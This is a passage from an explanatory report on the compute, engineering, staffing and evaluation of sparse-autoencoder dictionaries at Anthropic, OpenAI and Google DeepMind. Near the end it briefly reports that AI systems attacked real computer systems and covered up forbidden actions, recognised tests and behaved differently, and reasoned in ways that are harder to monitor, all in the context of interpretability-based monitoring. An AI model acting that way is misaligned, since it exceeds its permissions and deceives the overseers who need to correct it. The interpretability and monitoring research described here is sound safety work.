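These figures are approximate because each set the researchers tried was twice the size of the one before. If the ratio held for much larger dictionaries, a billion latents would need about 1.2 trillion different activations. Reusing stored activations reduces how much text the subject model must process, but the autoencoder still has to process every repeat, so the result does not show how fast the total number of training tokens must grow.

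Reuse is also riskier for rare concepts than these results suggest. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens has about an 85% chance of being absent from a random sample of 160 million tokens, and training on the same sample again cannot add it. Its absence would hardly affect the average error.

### How large would a complete dictionary be?

Neither laboratory knew how many features its model had. Templeton and colleagues gave no estimate and questioned whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem. They thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in the one layer they had studied. They believed that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, which they called untenable.

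OpenAI wrote that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might require "billions or trillions of features". An autoencoder with a billion latents would have about 60 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder. Training it would take roughly 850 to 3,600 times as much compute, depending on how the number of training tokens grows. By the same calculation, a trillion latents would take at least 70 million times as much.

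Both teams hoped for more efficient methods. One idea was to build autoencoders as mixtures of experts. Anthropic also hoped that gradients, which it had used for attribution, could help autoencoders learn rare features from less data.

Even these estimates assume that extra latents capture new features. Some do, such as the group of earthquake latents in Anthropic's two larger dictionaries, which had no counterpart in the smallest. Others only split an existing latent, as happened with base64 in 2023. Similarly, the smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven that were more specific.

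Michaud and colleagues describe how an autoencoder could use many of its latents on a common feature instead of finding rare ones. Some features may have several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, rather than being simply present or absent. An autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each active on a smaller arc. If the circle is common enough, this can lower the loss more than learning a rare feature would. In one simulation, where the most common feature was of this kind and all the others were simple, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

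They did not establish whether real autoencoders behave this way. In their experiments, latents accumulated on hollow shapes, where every point lies at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. The researchers considered this case more realistic. They also searched Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents pointing in nearly the same direction and found only a few.

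## How much compute did the work take?

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope took more than 20% as much compute to produce as GPT-3 took to train, or about 6 × 10^22 operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. OpenAI published enough to estimate the compute used for its 16-million-latent autoencoder, which was probably between 10^22 and 10^23 operations. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot make a similar estimate for its autoencoders.

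### The cost of training one autoencoder

An autoencoder with n latents, trained on activations of d numbers each, has about 2nd weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 4nd operations. Training must also work out how to change each weight, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations again. The total is:

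training cost ≈ 12 × latents × activation width × tokens

The same reasoning gives the usual rule for training language models, which is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, almost the same as the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI published in 2020.

We can check the formula for autoencoders against a timing from Google DeepMind. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight TPUv3 chips, Google's own machine-learning processors, handled a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. If the activations came from Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, the formula gives 2.3 × 10^13 operations per batch. At 45 milliseconds per batch, that is 52% of the chips' peak speed, compared with the team's own figure of 50.8%.

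### How sparse kernels cut the cost

The formula counts every weight on every token, although nearly all latents are zero. OpenAI avoided most of this work with *sparse kernels*, which are low-level programs for graphics processors that skip the zeros. Training consists of six large matrix multiplications, and Gao and colleagues found a way to shrink five of them:

| Multiplication | Ordinary cost per token | Cost with k active latents |
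|---|---|---|
| Encoder computes the value of every latent | 2nd | 2nd |
| Decoder builds the copy | 2nd | 2kd |
| Changes to the decoder's weights | 2nd | 2kd |
| Effect of each latent on the error | 2nd | 2kd |
| Changes to the encoder's weights | 2nd | 2kd |
| Changes to the bias c | 2nd | 2nd, but once per batch |

When two of the toy autoencoder's six latents are active, for example, the decoder needs only two of its six columns. With 16 million latents and k = 32, it needs about one column in 500,000. For the last row, the researchers instead summed the signals from the whole batch before doing a single multiplication, which works because the bias is the same for every token.

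The first row still takes a lot of compute, because all the latents must be calculated to find the largest. Total compute falls from 12nd to a little over 2nd, a reduction of up to six times. In practice, the encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the remaining compute. The kernels also save memory, and Gao and colleagues write that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest sizes.

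### An estimate for OpenAI's largest run

OpenAI trained 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, but it has never published the width of GPT-4's residual stream. The cost is proportional to this width:

| Assumed width | Without sparse kernels | With the full sixfold saving | Share of GPT-3's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 0.7 × 10^22 | 13% or 2% |
| 10,000 | 8.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 26% or 4% |
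| 12,288 (GPT-3's width) | 9.9 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 32% or 5% |
| 20,000 | 16.1 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^22 | 51% or 9% |

OpenAI used the kernels, so the actual compute was probably closer to the lower figure in each row. It would be somewhat above that figure because the saving reaches sixfold only in the limit and the extra loss for dead latents added about 10%.

Training GPT-4 took far more compute than training the autoencoder. OpenAI has not published the figure, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations. At a width of 10,000, the autoencoder would have taken 0.4% of that without sparse kernels and less than 0.1% with the full saving from them.

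OpenAI's researchers did not have enough compute to train their largest autoencoder until its error levelled off, yet even several times as much training would have used little compute compared with GPT-4. They were probably limited by their share of the company's compute, even though OpenAI had pledged their group a fifth of what it had secured by 2023.

Besides the largest run, the researchers trained ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small for comparison. They tried four learning rates and five penalty weights, and trained for eight passes through 6.4 billion tokens. By the formula, one such run with 131,072 latents takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of the unreduced figure for the GPT-4 run.

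### The cost of collecting activations

An autoencoder trains on the subject model's activations, so researchers must run that model first. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the subject model only processes the text without being trained on it. OpenAI took its activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, so it could have skipped the remaining layers in each run.

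GPT-4's parameter count is also undisclosed. If the model uses 200 billion parameters on each token, collecting 40 billion activations takes about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, as much as training the autoencoder at a width of 10,000 with the full saving from sparse kernels. Those kernels don't reduce the compute needed to collect the activations.

Reusing activations reduces the compute needed to collect them. If OpenAI made several passes through 6.4 billion tokens in the large run as well, it needed to collect only about a sixth as many activations as it would have without reuse. A lab can also use one set of activations to train many autoencoders for the same place in the model.

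Google DeepMind trained about 2,000 autoencoders. It saved the subject models' activations to disk, so a single run of a model could supply the data for every layer. Running Gemma 2 9B on one token takes about 18 billion operations, while training a dictionary of 131,072 latents on the resulting activations takes 5.6 billion. If the team had rerun the model for each autoencoder, it would have used more compute running the subject models than training the dictionaries.

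### Dividing the training among processors

At a width of 10,000, OpenAI's largest autoencoder would have about 336 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-3. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, stores two more numbers for each parameter, and OpenAI also stored a running average of the weights. If each number takes four bytes, the parameters and these extra numbers would take up 5.4 terabytes. A typical data-centre graphics processor of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory.

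There are two common ways to split such work among processors. In *data parallelism*, each processor has its own copy of the network and handles different tokens, and the processors then combine their updates to the weights. In *tensor parallelism*, each processor holds only a slice of every matrix. OpenAI combined the two and cut its largest autoencoder into 512 slices of 32,768 latents each.

Slicing complicates TopK because the k largest latents may be spread across any of the slices. The slices must exchange their top candidates to determine which latents are active. To keep this exchange small, the researchers capped what each slice could send at about twice an even share.

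Engineers often split the dozens of layers in a large language model among processors, so that one group can work while another sends data. This method was of no use for an autoencoder, which has only two layers, so OpenAI relied on large batches instead. Processors have to synchronise at every step, and larger batches reduce the waiting because the run takes fewer steps. With 131,072 tokens per batch, it takes about 305,000 steps, compared with nearly 10 million at 4,096 tokens.

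In tests on GPT-2 small, batch size made little difference to the error of fully trained autoencoders once the researchers had adjusted the other settings. But with a fixed amount of compute, larger batches substantially raised the lowest error they could reach.

If 512 processors each sustained 10^14 useful operations per second, they would need about 18 days for 8 × 10^22 operations and three days for 1.3 × 10^22. These speeds are illustrative, not OpenAI's.

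Google DeepMind trained most of its autoencoders on 8 TPUv3 chips each, and some, especially the widest, on 4 or 16 of the newer TPUv5p chips. At 45 milliseconds per batch, training an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

The team used data parallelism for its smallest dictionaries, whose training steps are so short that moving activations onto the chips becomes the bottleneck. For the rest, it used tensor parallelism as much as possible, because slices of an autoencoder exchange much less data than full copies, which have to share updates to every weight.

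### What Gemma Scope used

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope paper puts the total at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6.3 × 10^22 operations. The July 2024 announcement by Lieberum and colleagues instead gives about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model has 9.2 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so this is about 6.6 × 10^22 operations. The two figures are close, though the second leaves out some of the compute used for Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly on the predictions of a larger model.

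The formula gives a similar total. The team trained the smaller dictionaries in the release on 4 billion tokens, most others on 8 billion, and those with a million latents on 16 billion. Training one version of each dictionary would take about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. The team released roughly five versions of each, with different numbers of active latents, so the total is about 6 × 10^22.

By this estimate, about half of the compute went to the dictionaries with 131,072 latents that cover every layer of Gemma 2 9B. Another 30% went to the six dictionaries with a million latents. Each of these took 16 times as much compute as a dictionary with 131,072 latents on the same model, because it has eight times as many latents and was trained on twice as many tokens.

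OpenAI's single run on GPT-4 may have used more compute than all of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, or only about a fifth as much, depending on how much the sparse kernels saved. The two projects were broadly similar in size, but Google DeepMind spread its compute over some 2,000 autoencoders.

### Storing, reading and shuffling activations

Gemma Scope also required a lot of storage. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22.5 million gigabytes) of activations, which the announcement compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

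Each activation from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so one token takes up about 14 kilobytes. Eight billion tokens take up roughly 100 tebibytes for a single site in one layer. All the sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models come to about 17 pebibytes. The rest of the stored data came from the 27B model, the longer runs and some spare tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. They add that generating activations during training would make more sense for a group that was short of disk space or knew its exact settings in advance. Lieberum's team did not yet know its exact settings and wanted to be able to retrain autoencoders at will.

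Reading the data back fast enough was also a problem. A language model reads tokens of a few bytes each, but an autoencoder reads whole activations, which are much larger, and processes them very quickly. The disks had to deliver over a gibibyte per second to keep one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B supplied with data.

The team solved this by letting several training runs share the same data. Servers read a site's activations from disk into a buffer, and every autoencoder being trained on that site fetched its batches from there. Each server handled its own section of the data. Some runs were slower than others, or crashed, so each run kept a record of the batches it had already used and fetched the ones it had missed when the servers went through the data again. As a result, the autoencoders did not always receive the same activations in the same order, which the team accepted for the gain in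 speed.

Activations also need shuffling because they come out of the subject model in the order of the text. Neighbouring activations often concern the same topic, so a batch taken from a few documents would bias the dictionary towards their topics. A complete shuffle of 100 tebibytes is awkward because the data does not fit in one machine's memory. Google DeepMind instead shuffled in groups of about a million activations, which take up about 14 gigabytes. The researchers suspected that a perfect shuffle would not have improved the results much, but they did not test this systematically.

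### Why Gemma Scope 2 was harder to train

McDougall and colleagues write that Gemma Scope 2 posed greater engineering challenges than the first release. One reason is its size. It covers every layer of ten models, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists four autoencoders for each site in each layer, besides the transcoders.

The other reason is that some tools span several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. A model with 26 layers, such as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, therefore has 351 pairs of layers to connect instead of 26. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and the compute needed for ordinary training grows with it.

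The team adapted OpenAI's sparse kernels to reduce compute. Only active latents write to later layers, so skipping the inactive ones makes compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The kernels do not reduce the number of weights, and the team split the weights across many devices.

The team also saved time by starting from autoencoders it had already trained on single layers. Joining them produced many duplicates, since neighbouring layers often contain nearly the same latent. The team therefore went through the layers in order, and whenever it selected a latent, it ruled out the most similar ones in later layers. It began training the combined dictionary with a high number of active latents and gradually lowered that number over 50,000 steps. In a crosscoder trained this way, the latents' directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that the single-layer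 autoencoders had already learned much of what the crosscoder needed.

### Why there is no total for Anthropic

The formula requires the width of the activations and the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons. They used their scaling laws to choose the number of training steps that would give the 34-million-latent dictionary the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget, which they did not report.

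In its April update, Anthropic gave 200,000 steps as a reasonable default, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. That would total 0.4 to 0.8 billion tokens, far fewer than OpenAI's 40 billion. But the team varied the number of steps with the size of the run, so the default is a poor guide to how many tokens its largest dictionary was trained on.

Anthropic said it trained on the residual stream partly because the residual stream is narrower than the MLP layer, which saved compute. MLP layers are often four times as wide, and by the formula a dictionary of the same size would then take four times as much compute to train.

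According to the paper's list of contributions, the engineers also split each autoencoder across several processors with tensor parallelism. They expanded the system for collecting activations and, unlike Google DeepMind, built a shuffle that mixed the whole dataset. They sped up data loading during training and wrote software to run long chains of jobs in which each step depended on earlier ones.

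The team spent much of its effort catching mistakes. It regularly retrained a standard set of autoencoders to compare new ideas with a fixed reference and to notice when a code change had accidentally made results worse. After training, it still had to produce example texts and charts for millions of latents and build tools that could change a latent while Sonnet was running.

### What dead latents wasted

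A dead latent takes as much storage as a live one, and the encoder still calculates its value on every token. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead at the end of training, so about the same share of the weights, and of the ordinary training compute, went to latents that were of no use in the finished dictionary. The dictionary used nearly three times as much storage and compute per live latent as it would have if none had died. In the smallest dictionary, where only 2% were dead, the extra storage and compute were negligible.

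If only 7% of Anthropic's latents had been dead, as at OpenAI, it could have had the same 12 million live latents with a dictionary of about 13 million. Training that dictionary on the same number of tokens would have taken less than 40% of the compute, though it might not have learned exactly the same latents.

OpenAI would have wasted even more compute without its remedies for dead latents. When the researchers left these out in a test on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of the latents died. At that rate, each live latent takes ten times as much compute. Sparse kernels would not have solved this, because they cannot shrink the one multiplication that covers every latent, including the dead ones. The extra loss used 10% more compute, which was worthwhile given the potential tenfold waste.

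## How many people did the work, and did the laboratories keep investing?

Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet has 26 authors, OpenAI's on GPT-4 has nine, and Google DeepMind's on Gemma Scope has ten. These were large numbers for such a small field. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time jobs, 17 of them on its own team. All three laboratories still fund interpretability, but they have moved away from training ever larger dictionaries.

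### Anthropic's 26 authors

Templeton and colleagues write that scaling sparse autoencoders was "a major priority" of Anthropic's interpretability team in the eight months between the one-layer results and the Sonnet paper. Tom Henighan led the project, Shan Carter managed the team, and Chris Olah gave research guidance. An appendix lists who did what, and counting the names gives a rough picture of how the team divided the work:

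| Task | People named |
|---|---|
| Finding, testing and interpreting latents | 20 |
| Infrastructure, such as data handling and parallel training | 12 |
| Diagrams and visual design | 12 |
| Tools for steering the model and exploring latents | 9 |
| Training methods and scaling laws | 7 |
| Comparison with directions built from a few examples | 1 |

Most people did several of these tasks. More people worked on analysis than on any other task, but 14 of the 26 authors also worked on infrastructure, training or tools. Ten people helped clean up the team's code, and eight searched for safety-relevant latents.

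Jack Lindsey, who also led the steering experiments, is the only person credited with the comparison in the last row. He and Trenton Bricken also compared latents with single neurons, but neurons are a weak baseline. In the comparison with directions, the researchers adjusted the steering strengths by hand, and they wrote that it was still unclear whether the advantage they found would matter in practice.

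This allocation made sense for a project meant to test whether the method would work on a large model at all. But it left little evidence on whether a dictionary was worth the resources it required, a question that later influenced Google DeepMind's priorities.

### The teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" lists Leo Gao as the primary contributor and three other people as core contributors. Gao wrote the training code, worked on the sparse kernels and parallel training, and ran most of the scaling experiments. At Anthropic, about a dozen people shared the equivalent work.

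Of the core contributors, Tom Dupré la Tour studied shrinkage and Multi-TopK, and trained two other kinds of autoencoder for comparison. Henk Tillman worked on automated explanations and looked for interesting latents. Jeff Wu studied the effects of removing latents, built much of the public viewer, and managed the core researchers. Here too, only one person is credited with implementing baselines, which were other autoencoders.

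The other five authors had advisory or management roles, though some of their suggestions were important. Gabriel Goh proposed using TopK, and Alec Radford proposed including a floor in the scaling laws. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which the project was part of.

Eight people at Google DeepMind wrote the April 2024 paper on Gated autoencoders. All eight were also among the ten people who wrote Gemma Scope, for which the team trained hundreds of autoencoders.

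### Why author counts are not person-years

An author list doesn't show how long each person worked, so it can't be converted into person-years (one person working full-time for a year). Five of Anthropic's 26 authors are credited in the list of contributions only for work on safety-relevant latents, and another only for helping to add support for images. Others worked on nearly every part of the project. The interpretability team also had fewer members in April 2024 than the paper has authors, so at least nine authors either worked elsewhere in the company or joined the team within weeks of publication.

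Author lists also leave out some people who helped. Templeton and colleagues thank 11 others by name for help with datasets, images or reviewing the draft, as well as whole departments, including the one that ran the computing cluster. OpenAI's list of contributions credits Carroll Wainwright, who is not an author, with an idea and code that Dupré la Tour developed further.

A rough range for Anthropic is 2.3 to 17 person-years. The total would be about 17 if all 26 authors had worked full-time for the whole eight months, and about 2.3 if only the seven people credited with training methods had worked on the project, each half-time. The true figure is probably well below 17, because the team had hired ten people during 2023 and was still growing, and it also had groups working on attention and circuits.

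OpenAI did not publish how long its project took. If its four main contributors worked full-time for six months to a year, they put in two to four person-years. Neither range includes the work of building the language models or the computing clusters.

### OpenAI after the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by that date. This amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more processors.

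The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%.

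It is unclear how much this affected the work on autoencoders, although the researchers ran short of compute for their largest one. The team that produced the paper no longer existed when OpenAI published it in June.

Some of the researchers changed laboratories. Leike joined Anthropic in late May 2024, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists Wu as working there by January 2025. Callum McDougall, who co-wrote Anthropic's Sonnet paper, later led the paper on Gemma Scope 2 at Google DeepMind.

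OpenAI continued to use sparse autoencoders. In June 2025 its researchers, including Dupré la Tour, published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which examines why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They compared the activity of latents in GPT-4o before and after such training and found one associated with morally dubious characters. Steering with this latent could produce or reduce the bad behaviour. The autoencoder helped to explain one particular problem, a more modest use than mapping everything a model knows.

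In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Gao and other OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. Each neuron in these models connects to only a few others, so researchers can trace a simple calculation, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, without first training an autoencoder.

However, the researchers estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. A sparse autoencoder can be trained on an existing production model, whereas this method requires a new model, which would be far too expensive to build at the same scale.

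The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had also held talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, the interpretability company that published autoencoders for Llama models. According to the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

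In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata challenges the main reason for training sparse autoencoders, arguing that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. The evidence includes InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

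If language models are similar, researchers could study their neurons directly, and the dictionaries of 2024 would have been unnecessary. Cammarata claims to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the poor scores of neurons in Anthropic's 2023 blind test, though that test used a tiny language model and its results may not apply to large ones.

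### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind was the first of the three to announce a cutback. In March 2025, its interpretability team wrote in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The main reason was a practical test in which simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built from latents. The team had hoped that latents would be close to the concepts the model itself uses, which should have made them effective at this task.

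The team still saw a role for autoencoders in exploring a model when researchers do not yet know what to look for. But it no longer expected them to transform the field, and it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

By December 2025 the change went beyond autoencoders. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team would:

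- work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well
- choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage
- measure progress on tasks with results they can check

Five of the eight people who wrote the post had also worked on Gemma Scope, so most of those who changed their minds had helped build the dictionaries.

In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, cited an Anthropic study as an influence. The study examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in normal use, so the study addressed a safety problem in a current product.

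Google DeepMind nevertheless kept investing in autoencoders, and released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as the post. The team was still interested in using autoencoders, and had lost interest mainly in improving them for their own sake.

### Anthropic's route from dictionaries to monitoring

In April 2024, Anthropic planned to keep hiring into 2025. It was also setting up a small working group, shared by its interpretability team and the team that trains its models, to study model designs that might be easier to interpret.

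The next projects followed from problems with the Sonnet dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues called the spread of features across layers a "very fundamental" problem and did not know how to solve it. Anthropic introduced crosscoders in October 2024 to address it. Researchers can also use crosscoders to compare two models by finding which features they share and which only one has. A further note in February 2025 covered this use.

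In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for following the steps a model takes as it answers a single prompt. One applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which lets researchers connect latents into a sequence of steps instead of only listing them.

Anthropic's commitment was still growing in early 2025. Dario Amodei (2025), its chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent advances had made him increasingly focused on understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

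By 2026 the team was also using methods that did not need a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the idea of rebuilding an activation but replaced the sparse list of latents with ordinary text. The method uses two copies of the subject model:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
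2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction more accurate.

Nobody has to label millions of latents, because the tool's output is already in words. But a plausible description may be wrong, since training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the text to be true or readable. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Using the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this. Only four of the paper's 20 authors had worked on the Sonnet dictionaries.

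Another method, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It measures how small changes to an activation affect later parts of the model, then averages the results over many tokens to produce one matrix per layer. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic described a version that sorts activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

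Research on features continued. In May 2026, Anthropic published a study of how a feature's connections to later parts of a model can predict whether steering the model with that feature will work.

In December 2026 the company made the broader change explicit in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). According to the update, the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it would also continue more basic research on how models think and generalise.

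One reason is that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. Another is that recent AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and interpretability could help them find out.

Models were also becoming harder to monitor by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before answering. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If less of the reasoning appears in the text, monitors need to examine the activations instead.

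Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text have become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its production models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

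## How much of the model do the dictionaries capture?

How much of the model the dictionaries capture depends heavily on the measure. Anthropic's dictionaries captured at least 65% of the variance in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI's largest autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common test of how well GPT-4 still predicts text when the autoencoder's output replaces the original activations. Yet with that replacement, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Newer tools that replace part of every layer reproduced a small model's most likely next token about half the time.

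### Variance explained

*Variance explained* is one minus the normalised error, or about 85% when the toy autoencoder copies (3, 0, 2) as (2, 0, 1). Templeton and colleagues give a minimum of 65%, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Because variance is a squared distance, 35% unexplained variance means the error is about √0.35, or 59%, as long as the activation, measured from the average activation.

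The measure also weights errors in every direction equally, whether or not the model uses that direction. Suppose the next layer uses only the third number of (3, 0, 2). The copies (3, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2) both have a squared error of 4, but only the second keeps the number the layer uses. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise points out that two copies with equal errors can preserve different information for linear classifiers that read activations.

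A few very large values can further distort the share of variance explained. If a single direction accounts for 80% of the variance, an autoencoder that copies only that direction explains 80%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a version in which the direction of greatest variance bypasses the autoencoder. The bypass reduced the damage to predictions by 44% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by no more than 11% in eight other models.

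### Why the zero baseline flatters a dictionary

Downstream loss measures the damage to predictions directly. Gao and colleagues found that it followed reconstruction error closely when they changed only the number of latents, but the two could diverge in other cases, such as when they changed k after training. They also measured *KL divergence*, which compares all the predicted probabilities and so detects changes that don't affect the loss. For example, the loss stays the same if the right token keeps a probability of 50% while the other 50% moves from one wrong token to another.

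A raw loss is hard to judge, so researchers often convert it to a percentage, which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines as:

loss recovered = (Z − C) / (Z − M)

M is the model's normal loss, C is its loss with the copy inserted, and Z is its loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers have computed, so Z is very high. The table assumes that M is 2 and Z is 12. The last column uses a stricter baseline, a much weaker language model with a loss of 4.

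| Loss with the copy inserted | Recovered, compared with zeroing | Recovered, compared with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.18 | 98.2% | 91% |
| 3.00 | 90% | 50% |
| 4.00 | 80% | 0% |

A reconstruction that reduces the model's performance to that of the weaker model still scores 80% when the baseline is setting the activations to zero. The score also depends on where in the model the autoencoder is applied. Zeroing one MLP layer does less damage than zeroing the residual stream, because the rest of the stream stays intact. OpenAI's 98.2%, measured on the residual stream, is therefore not comparable with the 79% that Anthropic's main dictionary recovered on an MLP layer in 2023.

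Gao and colleagues put the 98.2% in a footnote. They preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss, which was about 10% of what GPT-4 took. On Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, that is still about six times as much as GPT-3 took. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary missed 90% of GPT-4's knowledge.

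The public Pythia models show the same contrast. They were all trained on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that inserting an autoencoder into Pythia-6.9B raised its loss from 2.97 to 3.20. The unmodified Pythia-1.4B, trained with about a fifth of the compute, had a loss of 3.19. But if zeroing the activations were as bad as guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8, the same autoencoder would recover 97% of the loss. Across the nine models, the added loss ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 and was largest for Pythia-6.9B.

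Researchers still use the zero baseline. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports loss recovered relative to it, but also gives the raw increase in loss and the KL divergence, which make it easier to judge how much the autoencoder worsens the model's predictions.

All these tests use the latents' exact values, whether or not anyone understands the latents. Gao and colleagues ran a harder test on GPT-2 small. They generated a simple explanation of each latent as a set of token patterns, estimated the latent's activity from the explanation alone, and built the copy from those estimates. This preserved more of GPT-2's performance than the weak baseline of explaining only which token tends to follow which. Larger and sparser autoencoders did better.

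### What the dictionaries leave out

The part of the activations that the dictionaries miss does not seem to be random noise, which might have mattered little. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than changing them randomly by the same amount. One possible reason is that a random change spreads across hundreds or thousands of directions, many of which later layers barely use.

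However, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) point out in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that this gap disappeared in follow-up studies that moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. The autoencoder's errors thus seem to affect things the model uses, but they are no more harmful than other realistic changes of the same size.

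Engels and colleagues then took 329 autoencoders from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and tested how much of their error a linear formula could predict from the original activation. Such a formula works well if a dictionary always misses the same directions. For example, if the toy autoencoder had no latent for the third coordinate, its error would always equal that coordinate, so the error for (3, 0, 2) would be (0, 0, 2). Errors from latents that switch on or off at the wrong time don't follow such a simple rule.

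About half of the autoencoders' reconstruction error was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. Shrinkage cannot explain most of this, because the predicted errors pointed about 60 degrees away from the activations. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active latents was held fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat. Compared with the linear part, it also seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on the two parts of one dictionary's error, 59% of the variance in the nonlinear part remained unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. The latents for the nonlinear part were also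 about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. Both parts raised the downstream loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part matters.

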